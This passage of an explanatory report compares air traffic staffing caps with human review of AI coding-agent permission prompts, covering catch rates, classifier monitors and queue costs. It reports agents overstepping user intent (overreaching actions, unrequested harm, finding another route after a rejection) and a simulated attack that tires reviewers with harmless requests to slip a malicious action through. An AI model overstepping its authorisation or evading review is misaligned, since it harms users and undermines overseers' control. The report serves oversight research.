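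EUROCONTROL's *Performance Review Report 2024* estimates that delays cost airspace users about €2.8 billion that year, far more than they saved from pressure to keep the price of air traffic control down. On these figures, Europe would have done better to pay for more controllers. When EUROCONTROL compares providers, it adds the cost of ground delay to the cost of providing the service, as *Economic cost-effectiveness* explains, so a provider can't look efficient simply by running short of staff.

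None of these figures includes the benefit of the limits. Judging whether the limits are worth the money requires knowing how many losses of separation they prevent, which can't be inferred from delay statistics.

### Fewer flights at Newark

When the shortage lasts for months, delaying flights one by one makes little sense, and regulators can instead tell airlines to schedule fewer flights, as the FAA did at Newark Liberty International Airport, near New York.

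The controllers who handle Newark's approaches have worked at a facility in Philadelphia since July 2024. By September 2025 the group had 22 certified controllers against a target of 46, and 14 of the 22 were due to return to New York by the end of July 2026. According to the Federal Register's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport* (2025), the FAA met with airlines for three days in May 2025 and issued an order on June 10. The order limited scheduled traffic to 68 takeoffs and landings an hour, compared with a normal target of 77, and to 56 while a runway was under construction. The FAA raised the limit to 72 starting October 26.

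In 2026 the FAA extended the limit of 72 until October 30, 2027. The Newark group had 28 certified controllers at the time of the extension, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief*.

The FAA justified the limits mainly on the grounds of delay. It found that letting the order expire would cause "significant delay and operational disruption", and it described its goal as maintaining safety while reducing delays (FAA, 2025). Without the order, flow managers would still have protected controllers by holding aircraft on the ground. The order replaced those unpredictable delays with a reduction in scheduled flights. The difference between 77 and 72 takeoffs and landings an hour comes to at most 85 a day over the 17 hours the limit covers.

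Insurance Journal's *FAA Extends Significant Flight Cuts at Newark Through October 2026* (2025) reports significantly fewer delays after the cuts. Telecommunications improvements and the reopened runway could also have reduced delays. About 75% of arrivals were on time under the limit of 72.

The FAA also had to decide whose flights to cut. It considered a lottery and more negotiations but chose to cut each airline's flights in proportion to the cuts it had accepted in May. It exempted foreign airlines and carriers with fewer than ten daily round trips, and barred competitors from replacing the cut flights. An airline that exceeds its allocation risks a fine of up to $75,000 per flight. The Port Authority, which runs the airport, objected that the limits kept it from making full use of its recent improvements.

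### The November 2025 order

The second US case was broader and much shorter. During a government shutdown, controllers worked without pay from October 3, 2025, and many facilities ran short of staff. FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required airlines to cut scheduled domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. at 40 busy airports. The cuts were to start at 4% on November 7 and rise to 6% on November 11, 8% on November 13 and 10% on November 14.

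This time the FAA gave safety as the main reason. It cited voluntary reports from pilots and controllers, signs of stress in its safety data, and unpredictable staff shortages that were adding to fatigue. It did not publish error counts with the order.

The cuts never reached 10%. The shutdown ended on November 12, and the FAA held the required cut at 6%, reduced it to 3% on November 14 and ended it on November 17 (FAA, *Cancellation of Emergency Order*, 2025). Reports of inadequate staffing ("staffing triggers") had fallen from a record 81 on November 8 to one on November 16 (FAA, 2025).

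While the order was in force, airlines canceled more than 1,000 flights on some days, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Ends Mandatory Flight Cuts* (2025). But on November 16, they canceled only 0.25% of flights at the 40 airports when the order still required 3%, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The FAA said it was considering penalties.

It is impossible to tell from this episode whether the cuts prevented errors, because controllers began returning to work within days. If errors rise with the square of traffic, as Seelhorst and Hansen estimated for approach facilities, a 6% cut would have reduced them by about 12%. The order was also poorly matched to staffing, since it required the same percentage cut at all 40 airports, however many controllers each had. A shortage at an en route center can also affect flights that use none of those airports.

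Another part of the order was better targeted. It let facilities refuse optional work, such as practice approaches, parachute flights and some radar services for small aircraft, but only when they were short-staffed. Refusing these requests is far less disruptive than canceling airline flights.

### Why hospitals can't copy the airports

Flow managers can hold an aircraft at the gate because it is safe there. The passengers lose time and the airline loses money, but the danger that the limit guards against doesn't grow while they wait. Leaving a scan unread is not safe in the same way, because the patient may be getting sicker.

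Airlines also suffer from overload and can respond by scheduling fewer flights or lobbying for more controllers. A doctor who orders a scan doesn't pay for the radiologist's time and may not know how long the queue is. Once a hospital has taken a scan, it can't cancel it the way an airline cancels a flight, because somebody eventually has to read it.

The closest equivalent to a ground delay would be to limit scans before they happen. Hospitals could turn down scans that are unlikely to help the patient, and the American College of Radiology describes inappropriate imaging as "pervasive". If doctors can tell which scans are unnecessary, this would reduce the workload without making sick patients wait longer. Booking fewer useful scans would only move the wait from the radiologist's list to the appointment list, where turnaround statistics like Christensen's don't include it.

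## How often do people catch dangerous AI agent actions, and does volume matter?

In the largest experiment on this question, people rejected only about one in seven clearly dangerous commands that a coding agent appeared to propose. They did worse after dozens of harmless requests, but even early in a session they rejected fewer than one in five. Smaller experiments have found higher catch rates when bad items were common. No study has varied only the length of the queue.

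### What the reviewer sees

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which work on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long required approval by default before running a command or changing a file (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

The permission prompt typically shows the command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The user can approve the command, reject it or tell the tool to stop asking about commands of that kind. An approved command runs at once, and some effects are irreversible. If the user rejects a command, the agent may try to get the same result another way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that tools let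 users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach.

Users may face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. Unlike a radiologist, the reviewer is usually the person who asked for the work and wants it finished.

Claude Code no longer works this way by default. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a classifier (another language model) checks actions and blocks risky ones. By November 12, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The user gets prompts again if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

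### One dangerous command per session

The main evidence comes from Anthropic's announcement of that change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered.

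The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is likely between about 11.5% and 15.7%. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so a few careless people couldn't skew the results much, as they could in the radiology experiment with five readers.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group. If the two groups included everyone, the overall rate implies that roughly 300 testers saw the command late. If some testers fell in between, the late group was smaller and the 5% figure is less certain.

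Even if volume caused the whole decline, it would explain few of the misses. If every tester had performed as well as those early in a session, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and still missed 874. Poor attention at the start was a much bigger problem than the later decline, so a workload cap could have only a limited effect.

The decline has several possible causes. Testers may have tired, or they may have come to expect harmless prompts after seeing 50 of them, as in the prevalence effect. The late group may also have contained different people. Someone who approves everything instantly gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads each one, so if the researchers made the swap at a set time, the late group would include more of the careless testers. Tasks that require many commands may differ in other ways too. Randomizing the number of prompts before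 the swap would have removed most of these differences between the groups, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers did this.

### Would people protect their own computers better?

The test environment was easy to replace, so a command that deleted every file would do far less harm there than on a programmer's own machine. Some testers may have recognized the danger and approved the command anyway. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual, so the 13.6% figure could be too low or too high for ordinary work.

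It is also unclear how well the testers could judge a command. Anthropic describes them as "professional testers" in its article but as developers in the chart's caption, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

Anthropic sells the product that the study supports, and it published the results to justify a new default. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how often testers rejected harmless ones. Without that false alarm rate, we can't tell whether the testers were bad at recognizing danger or just reluctant to reject anything.

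Usage data allow a rough estimate of how well the testers could tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at the same rate, their d′ was about 0.8, which is very low. With that d′, they would have had to reject 22% of harmless prompts to catch half of the dangerous ones. This calculation assumes that they read each prompt and weighed the evidence, since testers who clicked without reading had no threshold for rejection to adjust.

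Anthropic also used a language model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These users were working on real projects, but they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor incidents in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented no harm.

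### Did the classifier catch what people missed?

Anthropic ran its classifier on the same 1,053 commands, of which it blocked 937 (89%). The published counts are enough to complete the comparison.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People were a poor backup for the classifier. They caught 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch. Using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone, which Willison points out would still have let 11% through.

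The classifier may do worse on less obvious cases. In March 2026, Anthropic reported testing it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. "Clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite the project's history. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000.

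Anthropic wrote at the time that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The tester study doesn't contradict this, because it measured how people typically review commands, not how well they can review them when they try. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What users do with permission prompts

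Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August announcement. In March, the company put the figure at 93%. It gives no dates or definitions for either number, so the difference may not be a trend.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands. Judged by approval rate, the classifier would look more careless than people because it let through 99.6% of harmless actions.

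By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before larger tasks. Many of these rejections are probably about design preferences rather than safety, but they show that users do read some requests and push back, at least when they have an opinion on the subject.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they get. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or JavaScript program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. About 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

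In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of those reports, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information (some reports involved both). These reports can't show how often either problem leads to harm, because people don't usually file reports when nothing goes wrong.

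Developers' own accounts are similar. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. The share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools.

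Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more carefully. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The sample wasn't representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

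Developers also do little to supervise agents between prompts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that the developers interviewed rarely monitored agents in real time. The most visible form of oversight was reviewing the results afterwards, which is too late to stop an irreversible action.

### Experiments with higher catch rates

People did much better in an experiment on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided whether to approve each action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions and rejected only about 6% of the actions the task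 required. They averaged about eight seconds per action.

Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain the gap. Nearly two in five actions were bad, the session was short, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. Not all of the seven actions were dangerous, either. Thirty of the 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 let the assistant post publicly that the user was traveling. Participants may have been happy with some of the approvals counted as failures.

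Yan's results give no sign that a shorter queue makes people more careful. Two other groups saw fewer prompts. In one, a model handled routine actions and sent participants ten others, including all seven bad ones. They blocked 53.9% of the bad actions. In the other, participants wrote their own rules, then saw 10.9 prompts on average and blocked about 40% of the bad actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 81% of their rules, but approved two thirds of the bad actions they were asked about. The groups differed in more than the number of prompts, though, and even 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

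Reviewers can also miss a problem after minutes of checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Two of the agent's six solutions were correct, two failed an automatic check, and two passed the check despite a hidden flaw. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden flaws (39%).

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required test, so lack of effort wasn't the main reason for the failures. But they often did the wrong kind of checking. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a bill. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, but rerunning the supplied example might not. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the flaw but didn't recognize it. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix the flaw, they still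 rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The share of flaws participants fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. This is the opposite of a vigilance decrement, but between the two sets participants saw their results and learned that they had missed flaws. Six tasks are also far fewer than a day's worth of permission prompts.

A visible failure may briefly make people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second group had only six people, and the paper's totals imply that these counts leave out one success from one of the groups. If it belongs to the second group, that group's rate doubles. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

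### Do reviewers approve more over time?

Reviewers may also get into the habit of approving over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people in the same projects declined over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient toward all code.

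Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. Agents improved during the study, and reviewers may have learned which tasks to give them. Code with fewer problems would get more approvals and need fewer comments even if reviewers were as careful as before. If habituation is the cause, it builds up over many weeks, and a night's rest probably wouldn't reverse it.

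### Does the design of agents push people out?

In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human oversight fails largely because of how agents are designed. They wrote that developers design agents to finish tasks quickly and treat oversight as an extra. Users then have to pursue a goal and monitor the agent at the same time, with more information than anyone can read. The researchers also argued that because the agent usually succeeds, users stop paying attention and gradually lose the skills needed to notice a mistake.

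The paper also describes a hypothetical feedback loop, but doesn't show that it has occurred. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, tired users who approve fluent, confident summaries will teach it to produce more of them, which would make careful review even less likely.

The tester study supports part of this argument. Testers missed most dangerous commands early in a session, before long hours could have tired them, which suggests that something is wrong with the prompts or the reviewer's role. The study provides little evidence about the loss of skills, which would take much longer than one session.

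Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they argue, while an agent asks for permission to act as part of a plan that is already under way. They agree that better tools would help but argue that no interface can fix the fatigue of long sessions, so they also call for enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. They cite no trial of either measure with people who approve agents' actions.

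Anthropic and Mitchell's group agree that people stop reading prompts. Anthropic has responded by handing most of the decisions to a classifier. Mitchell and colleagues also favor automated checks but want developers to redesign the human's role so that people stay engaged. The choice between these approaches depends largely on whether people could catch dangerous actions if prompts were clearer. Researchers could test this by showing half the participants raw commands and the other half plain descriptions of the commands' effects, with the same number of prompts for everyone.

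## What would a cap cost in an AI agent approval queue?

A volume cap can raise the catch rate among the requests that people review. It raises total catches only if the organization holds the overflow, refuses it or gives it to fresh reviewers. If agents carry out the overflow unreviewed, total catches fall, because even a tired reviewer catches something. In the example below, a fully staffed cap costs about $67,000 for each additional catch. Most of that pays for people who review for less than half an hour a day, so the cost would be far lower if short breaks restored reviewers' attention.

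### One queue with and without a cap

Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 approval requests a day, two of them dangerous, and four reviewers handle 500 each. Each reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% after that. These are the catch rates Anthropic reported for testers early in a session and after 50 or more prompts. The sudden drop at 50 is an assumption, and so is the idea that volume causes it. The average catch rate is then

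(50 × 17% + 450 × 5%) ÷ 500 = 6.2%

which means about one catch every eight days.

With a cap of 50, the company needs 40 reviewers to cover every request. They catch 17% of the dangerous requests, or about one every three days. The 36 additional reviewers add 0.216 catches a day, so each extra catch takes about 167 reviewer-days. If a reviewer costs $400 a day, which is an assumption, each extra catch costs about $67,000.

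If the company keeps four reviewers and releases the overflow without review, the reviewers see only 200 of the 2,000 requests. They catch 17% of the dangerous requests among those 200, or 1.7% of all dangerous requests. The number of dangerous actions caught falls by almost three quarters, but a manager who audited only the reviewed requests would see the catch rate nearly triple.

With better reviewers, a cap costs less per bad request caught, but letting requests above the cap through without review does more harm. The second column assumes reviewers catch 80% of bad requests among the first 50 requests they review and 40% after that.

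| | 17% falling to 5% | 80% falling to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, 4 reviewers | 6.2% caught | 44% caught |
| Cap of 50, 40 reviewers | 17% caught | 80% caught |
| Cap of 50, 4 reviewers, overflow released | 1.7% caught | 8% caught |
| Reviewer-days per extra catch with 40 reviewers | 167 | 50 |
| Cost per extra catch | $67,000 | $20,000 |

On cost alone, the fully staffed cap is worthwhile if the average dangerous action that gets through does more than $67,000 of damage, or more than $20,000 with the better reviewers. The 40 reviewers in the first column would still miss 83% of the dangerous requests.

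### What determines the cost per catch?

Each additional reviewer takes 50 requests that a tired colleague would otherwise have handled. The cost of an extra catch is therefore

reviewer-days per extra catch = 1 ÷ (50 × base rate × gain in catch rate)

With a base rate of 0.001 and a gain of 0.12, this gives 167 reviewer-days for each extra catch. With eight reviewers and a looser cap of 250, the company would spend less and catch less, but each extra catch would still take 167 reviewer-days.

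The base rate of one dangerous request in 1,000 is a guess, and the number of reviewer-days needed for each extra catch depends heavily on it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how OpenAI staff use Codex, the company's coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval, and an automated reviewer denied 7 of those. If all seven denials were correct and the automated reviewer missed nothing, the base rate would be about 1%, and each extra catch would take 17 reviewer-days instead of 167. At a base rate of one in 10,000, it would take 1,667.

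If 7.2% of actions need approval, as in the same snapshot, 2,000 requests correspond to about 28,000 actions. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 44 tool calls per session over a week of GitHub Copilot use. At that rate, the company in the example would run roughly 640 agent sessions a day, although the two products may not be comparable.

The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who has seen 50 requests is finished for the day. At 30 seconds per request, that is 25 minutes of work. Together, the 40 reviewers spend no more time reviewing than the original four did, so the extra cost is pay for idle time. If they could do other useful work for the rest of the day, the cap would cost much less.

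It would also cost less if breaks restored the catch rate. Suppose a half-hour break after every 50 requests brings a reviewer's catch rate back to 17%. One person could then review 400 requests in just under seven hours, and five reviewers could cover the whole queue. That is one more person than the company has now, and each extra catch would cost about $1,900.

No one has tested whether breaks restore performance in people who approve agents' actions. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour, but English mammogram readers seem to have recovered only partly. If the testers who saw many prompts were careless to begin with, neither breaks nor a cap would help.

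A cap could also lead reviewers to reject more harmless requests. Suppose the fall from 17% to 5% comes entirely from a higher decision threshold, with d′ fixed at about 0.8, the estimate for Anthropic's testers. Fresh reviewers would then reject about 60 more harmless requests a day than the original four, or nearly 300 for each additional harmful request they catch.

### When does a cap raise total catches?

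The break-even condition compares how much danger still reaches a reviewer with how much better that reviewer performs. A cap raises total catches only if

share of dangerous requests reviewed > catch rate without the cap ÷ catch rate with it

In the first version of the example, the threshold is 6.2 ÷ 17, or 36%. In the second, it is 44 ÷ 80, or 55%. If dangerous requests are spread evenly through the stream, the company would have to review about 730 requests a day to break even in the first version and 1,100 in the second. With a cap of 50, that would take 15 and 22 reviewers, respectively.

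Without more staff or working time, a cap that releases a random part of the stream can't meet this condition just by removing the reviews done by tired reviewers. It would have to make reviewers more careful from the first request, perhaps because they know only 50 are coming. Their catch rate would need to exceed 62% in the first version, ten times the uncapped average. In the second version it would need to exceed 440%, which is impossible.

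A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) seems to contradict this. An automated guard scored 125 agent actions for risk and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer who began to tire after 25 reviews. Such filtering by risk is an alternative to a plain cap. The share of dangerous actions that got through was 57% when the guard sent everything and 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions. The improvement depended on the guard choosing which actions to release without review, since releasing the same number at random would have let more dangerous actions through. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it.

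Releasing overflow also makes attacks easier. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the guard sent most routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions tired the reviewer enough that the malicious one got through 40% of the time. Under a cap that releases overflow, the attacker only has to use up the cap, and the next action runs without review.

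Refusing the overflow avoids this problem but blocks a lot of useful work. In the example, four capped reviewers would leave 1,800 requests a day to be refused automatically, about 1,798 of them harmless. Agents could recover from some refusals. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable alternative in more than half of the cases where the automated reviewer turned it down. But that reviewer gave a reason, and telling an agent that the reviewers have reached their limit would not help it find an alternative.

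### What if the overflow waits?

Holding the overflow keeps the dangerous requests from running, but the backlog grows by 1,800 requests a day and reaches 9,000 after a five-day week. The four reviewers together clear 200 a day, so they would need 45 working days to get through it, and the company would in effect have refused most of the requests without telling anyone.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proves the general version of this for institutions such as patent offices and courts. A cap on review time guarantees that reviewers never work beyond it, however much work arrives, but it doesn't limit the backlog. If the work admitted to the queue exceeds the cap on average, the backlog grows forever. The institution then has to ration admission, for instance with a quota for each submitter or a lottery.

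Naito sees an advantage in making the overload visible, because people can then argue about who should wait instead of letting review quality decline unnoticed. A quota would be easier to apply to agents than to patent applicants, since a company can limit how many agents each employee runs.

Naito's cap limits reviewers' time rather than the number of items. That would suit agent requests, because they range from listing the files in a folder to running a long script, and a cap of 50 items would count each of these as one.

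Hiring enough reviewers for today's queue may not solve the problem for long. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. At that rate, the example's team of 40 reviewers would have to grow to 52 after one year and 68 after two.

### What slower reviews do to the queue

A rate cap adds time to every request, and a simple queueing model shows how much. Suppose requests arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, so most reviews are short and a few are long. Let λ be the number of requests that arrive per hour and μ the number one reviewer can complete per hour. The reviewer is then busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time.

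With 100 requests an hour and an average review of 30 seconds, λ is 100, μ is 120 and ρ is 5/6. The derivation in *Elementary Queuing Theory Notes* has two steps:

1. The average number of requests waiting or under review is ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), which is 5.
2. By Little's law, that number equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request spends in the system. Five requests at 100 an hour gives 0.05 hours, or 3 minutes.

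Together, the steps give a mean total time of 1 ÷ (μ − λ). Of the 3 minutes, half a minute is review and the other 2.5 minutes are waiting.

Now suppose a rate cap doubles the average review to 60 seconds. One reviewer can complete only 60 requests an hour and falls behind by 40. After eight hours, 320 requests are waiting, which is more than five hours of work. The company needs a second reviewer, and if the two share one queue, the mean total time is

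review time ÷ (1 − ρ²) = 1 minute ÷ (1 − 25/36) ≈ 3.3 minutes

where ρ is again 5/6, because each reviewer now gets half as many requests and takes twice as long over each.

| Average review | Reviewers | Share of time busy | Mean total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 | 83% | 3.0 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 1 | can't keep up | grows without limit |
| 60 seconds | 2, separate queues | 83% | 6.0 minutes |
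| 60 seconds | 2, shared queue | 83% | 3.3 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 3, shared queue | 56% | 1.2 minutes |

Doubling the review time therefore doubles the staff but adds only about 16 seconds to the total time, if the reviewers share a queue. With separate queues, one reviewer can sit idle while requests pile up for the other. Many coding tools work like separate queues, since each user approves only their own agents' requests.

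When a queue is this busy, a small rise in arrivals can greatly increase delays. With a single reviewer who takes 30 seconds per request, the mean total time for a request, including the wait, rises from 3 minutes at 100 arrivals an hour to 6 minutes at 110 and 30 minutes at 118.

Uneven review times also lengthen the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for one reviewer:

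mean wait before review = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × mean review time

Here v is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. It is 1 in the simple model and 0 if every review takes equally long. Suppose 95 of every 100 requests take 20 seconds and the other five take 220 seconds. The average review still takes 30 seconds, but the mean total time rises from 3 minutes to 4.4 minutes. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the mean total time would be 1.75 minutes. A strict minimum review time would remove the shortest reviews and make review times more alike, so the table probably overstates waits under that kind of rate cap.

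Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how a rational reviewer would respond to a long queue. Time spent checking one item delays all the others, so the reviewer skips any item whose risk of error is below

cost of delaying the queue ÷ (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)

As the queue gets busier, the numerator grows and the reviewer lets more items through unchecked. This result is theoretical, with no data on real reviewers. If it is right, an enforced minimum review time would stop reviewers from clearing a long queue by skimming, and overload would cause delays instead of missed errors.

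The value of paying a second salary for slower reviews depends on how much they raise the catch rate, which no one has measured for agent requests. At 100 requests an hour, an eight-hour day brings 800 requests, of which 0.8 are dangerous at the assumed base rate. If the extra 30 seconds raised the catch rate by five percentage points, each extra catch would take 25 reviewer-days and cost $10,000, which is much better value than the fully staffed volume cap. But in most laboratory tests, a forced delay did not help people find rare targets, so the second salary might buy no extra catches.

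### Idle agents and the people waiting for them

If 100 requests arrive an hour and the mean total time is 3 minutes, five agents are waiting on average. Part of the cost is computing. While an agent works, the model provider keeps a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess all of it at each step, but discards the cache if the agent is idle for too long.

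*TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of its researchers' own sessions with Claude Code and Codex, found that caches began to expire after about five minutes of inactivity and were nearly always gone after an hour. Keeping them while people were thinking would have saved at most 12.8% of the total cost, or an average of $0.19 per affected step. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in GitHub Copilot, where the cache covered 90% of the model's input within a turn but only 55% when the agent resumed after a new user message.

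These costs are small next to reviewers' pay. In the simple queue, about 19% of requests take longer than five minutes, even though the mean is three. A typical Claude step in the *TraceLab* data reads about 126,000 tokens (short pieces of text) from the cache. At the highest Claude prices in the paper, reading them again without the cache would cost about $0.73 more. The extra cost would be at most $14 an hour for the simple queue, and about $1,300 for a day's 1,800 held requests. The 36 additional reviewers in the volume-cap example cost $14,400 a day.

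The larger cost comes when a person is waiting for the agent. If a user's time is worth $50 an hour, the same as a reviewer's, five agents waiting for approval could waste $250 an hour. With 60-second reviews, a third reviewer would reduce the average number of waiting agents from 5.5 to 2. That reviewer would pay for themselves if about three in ten of the waiting agents were delaying a user.

In the *TraceLab* sessions, the agent spent 92% of the elapsed time waiting for the user's next message, mostly in sessions left open for hours or days. SyFI TraceLab, the project's website, gives a median wait of about 86 seconds, but between a fifth and a third of waits lasted more than five minutes. These waits were for new instructions, not approvals. If users are as slow to answer approval prompts, a dedicated team with a 3-minute queue might be slower than the typical user but much faster than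 one who is away from the computer.

A single unanswered request can also stop an agent left to work overnight. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for a project). This gives a rough idea of how much interruptions reduce output, but productive users may also be more likely to choose auto mode.

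### Users who switch approval off

A cap does not protect users whose agents bypass the queue. Trębacz and colleagues write that approval prompts frustrate users, and that some respond by giving Codex full access to their computers. A "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own users had let Codex run any command that began with "python".

Salerno and colleagues heard similar complaints. One practitioner said that prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". At that pace, a user would reach a cap of 50 in just over eight minutes. In their survey, 20.6% of respondents approved requests by default, while 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

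With 40 reviewers and a 17% catch rate, a capped queue catches more dangerous requests than an uncapped one until 64% of them bypass the queue. With the better reviewers, the break-even point is 45%. The cap becomes less efficient well before then. If it caused a fifth of all requests to leave the queue, the company could manage with 32 reviewers, but each extra catch would take 189 reviewer-days instead of 167.

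With enough reviewers, a cap needn't make anyone wait longer, so users have little reason to switch approval off. They have a strong reason if requests over the cap are held until a reviewer is free. The users with the most requests would then wait most often, and if they are the first to switch approval off, the queue will no longer cover the agents that most need watching.

### Handing requests to somebody else

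Spreading requests over 40 people also means most reviewers judge work they didn't ask for. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67.3% of respondents said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. Reviewers who don't know the task have to read about it before they can judge whether a request fits. If the reading adds 30 seconds per request, total review time doubles from about 17 hours a day to 33. The 40 reviewers have time for this, but the original four would each need more than eight hours a day.

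Some dangers also become visible only when several requests are seen together. One reviewer might approve copying a file of passwords into a project folder, and another might approve publishing the folder. Each request could look harmless to someone who hadn't seen the other. A cap makes it more likely that different reviewers will handle requests from the same task, because a reviewer can reach the limit partway through it.

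The company could reduce this risk by sending all of an agent's requests to the same reviewer and letting that person finish the task before the cap applies. But reviewers would no longer share a queue. With two reviewers who each take 60 seconds per request, the mean total time could rise from 3.3 minutes toward 6 minutes.

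## What else could the same reviewer hours buy?

If a good automated filter picked the riskiest 200 of the company's 2,000 daily requests, the same four reviewers would catch about two and a half times as many dangerous ones as they do now. Radiologists in a large Swedish breast-screening trial that used this kind of sorting did 44% less reading and found more cancers. For AI agents, the evidence for sending fewer requests to people comes mostly from simulations. Some human studies support planted test items, second reviewers and plan review, but few of those studies involved people who approve agents' actions.

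### Sending people only the riskiest requests

Suppose the filter scores every request, sends 200 to the four reviewers (50 each) and lets the other 1,800 run. If 90% of the dangerous requests are among the 200, and fresh reviewers catch 17% of those they see, the company catches 15.3% of all dangerous requests (0.9 × 17%). The last column repeats the calculation for the better reviewers from the previous section.

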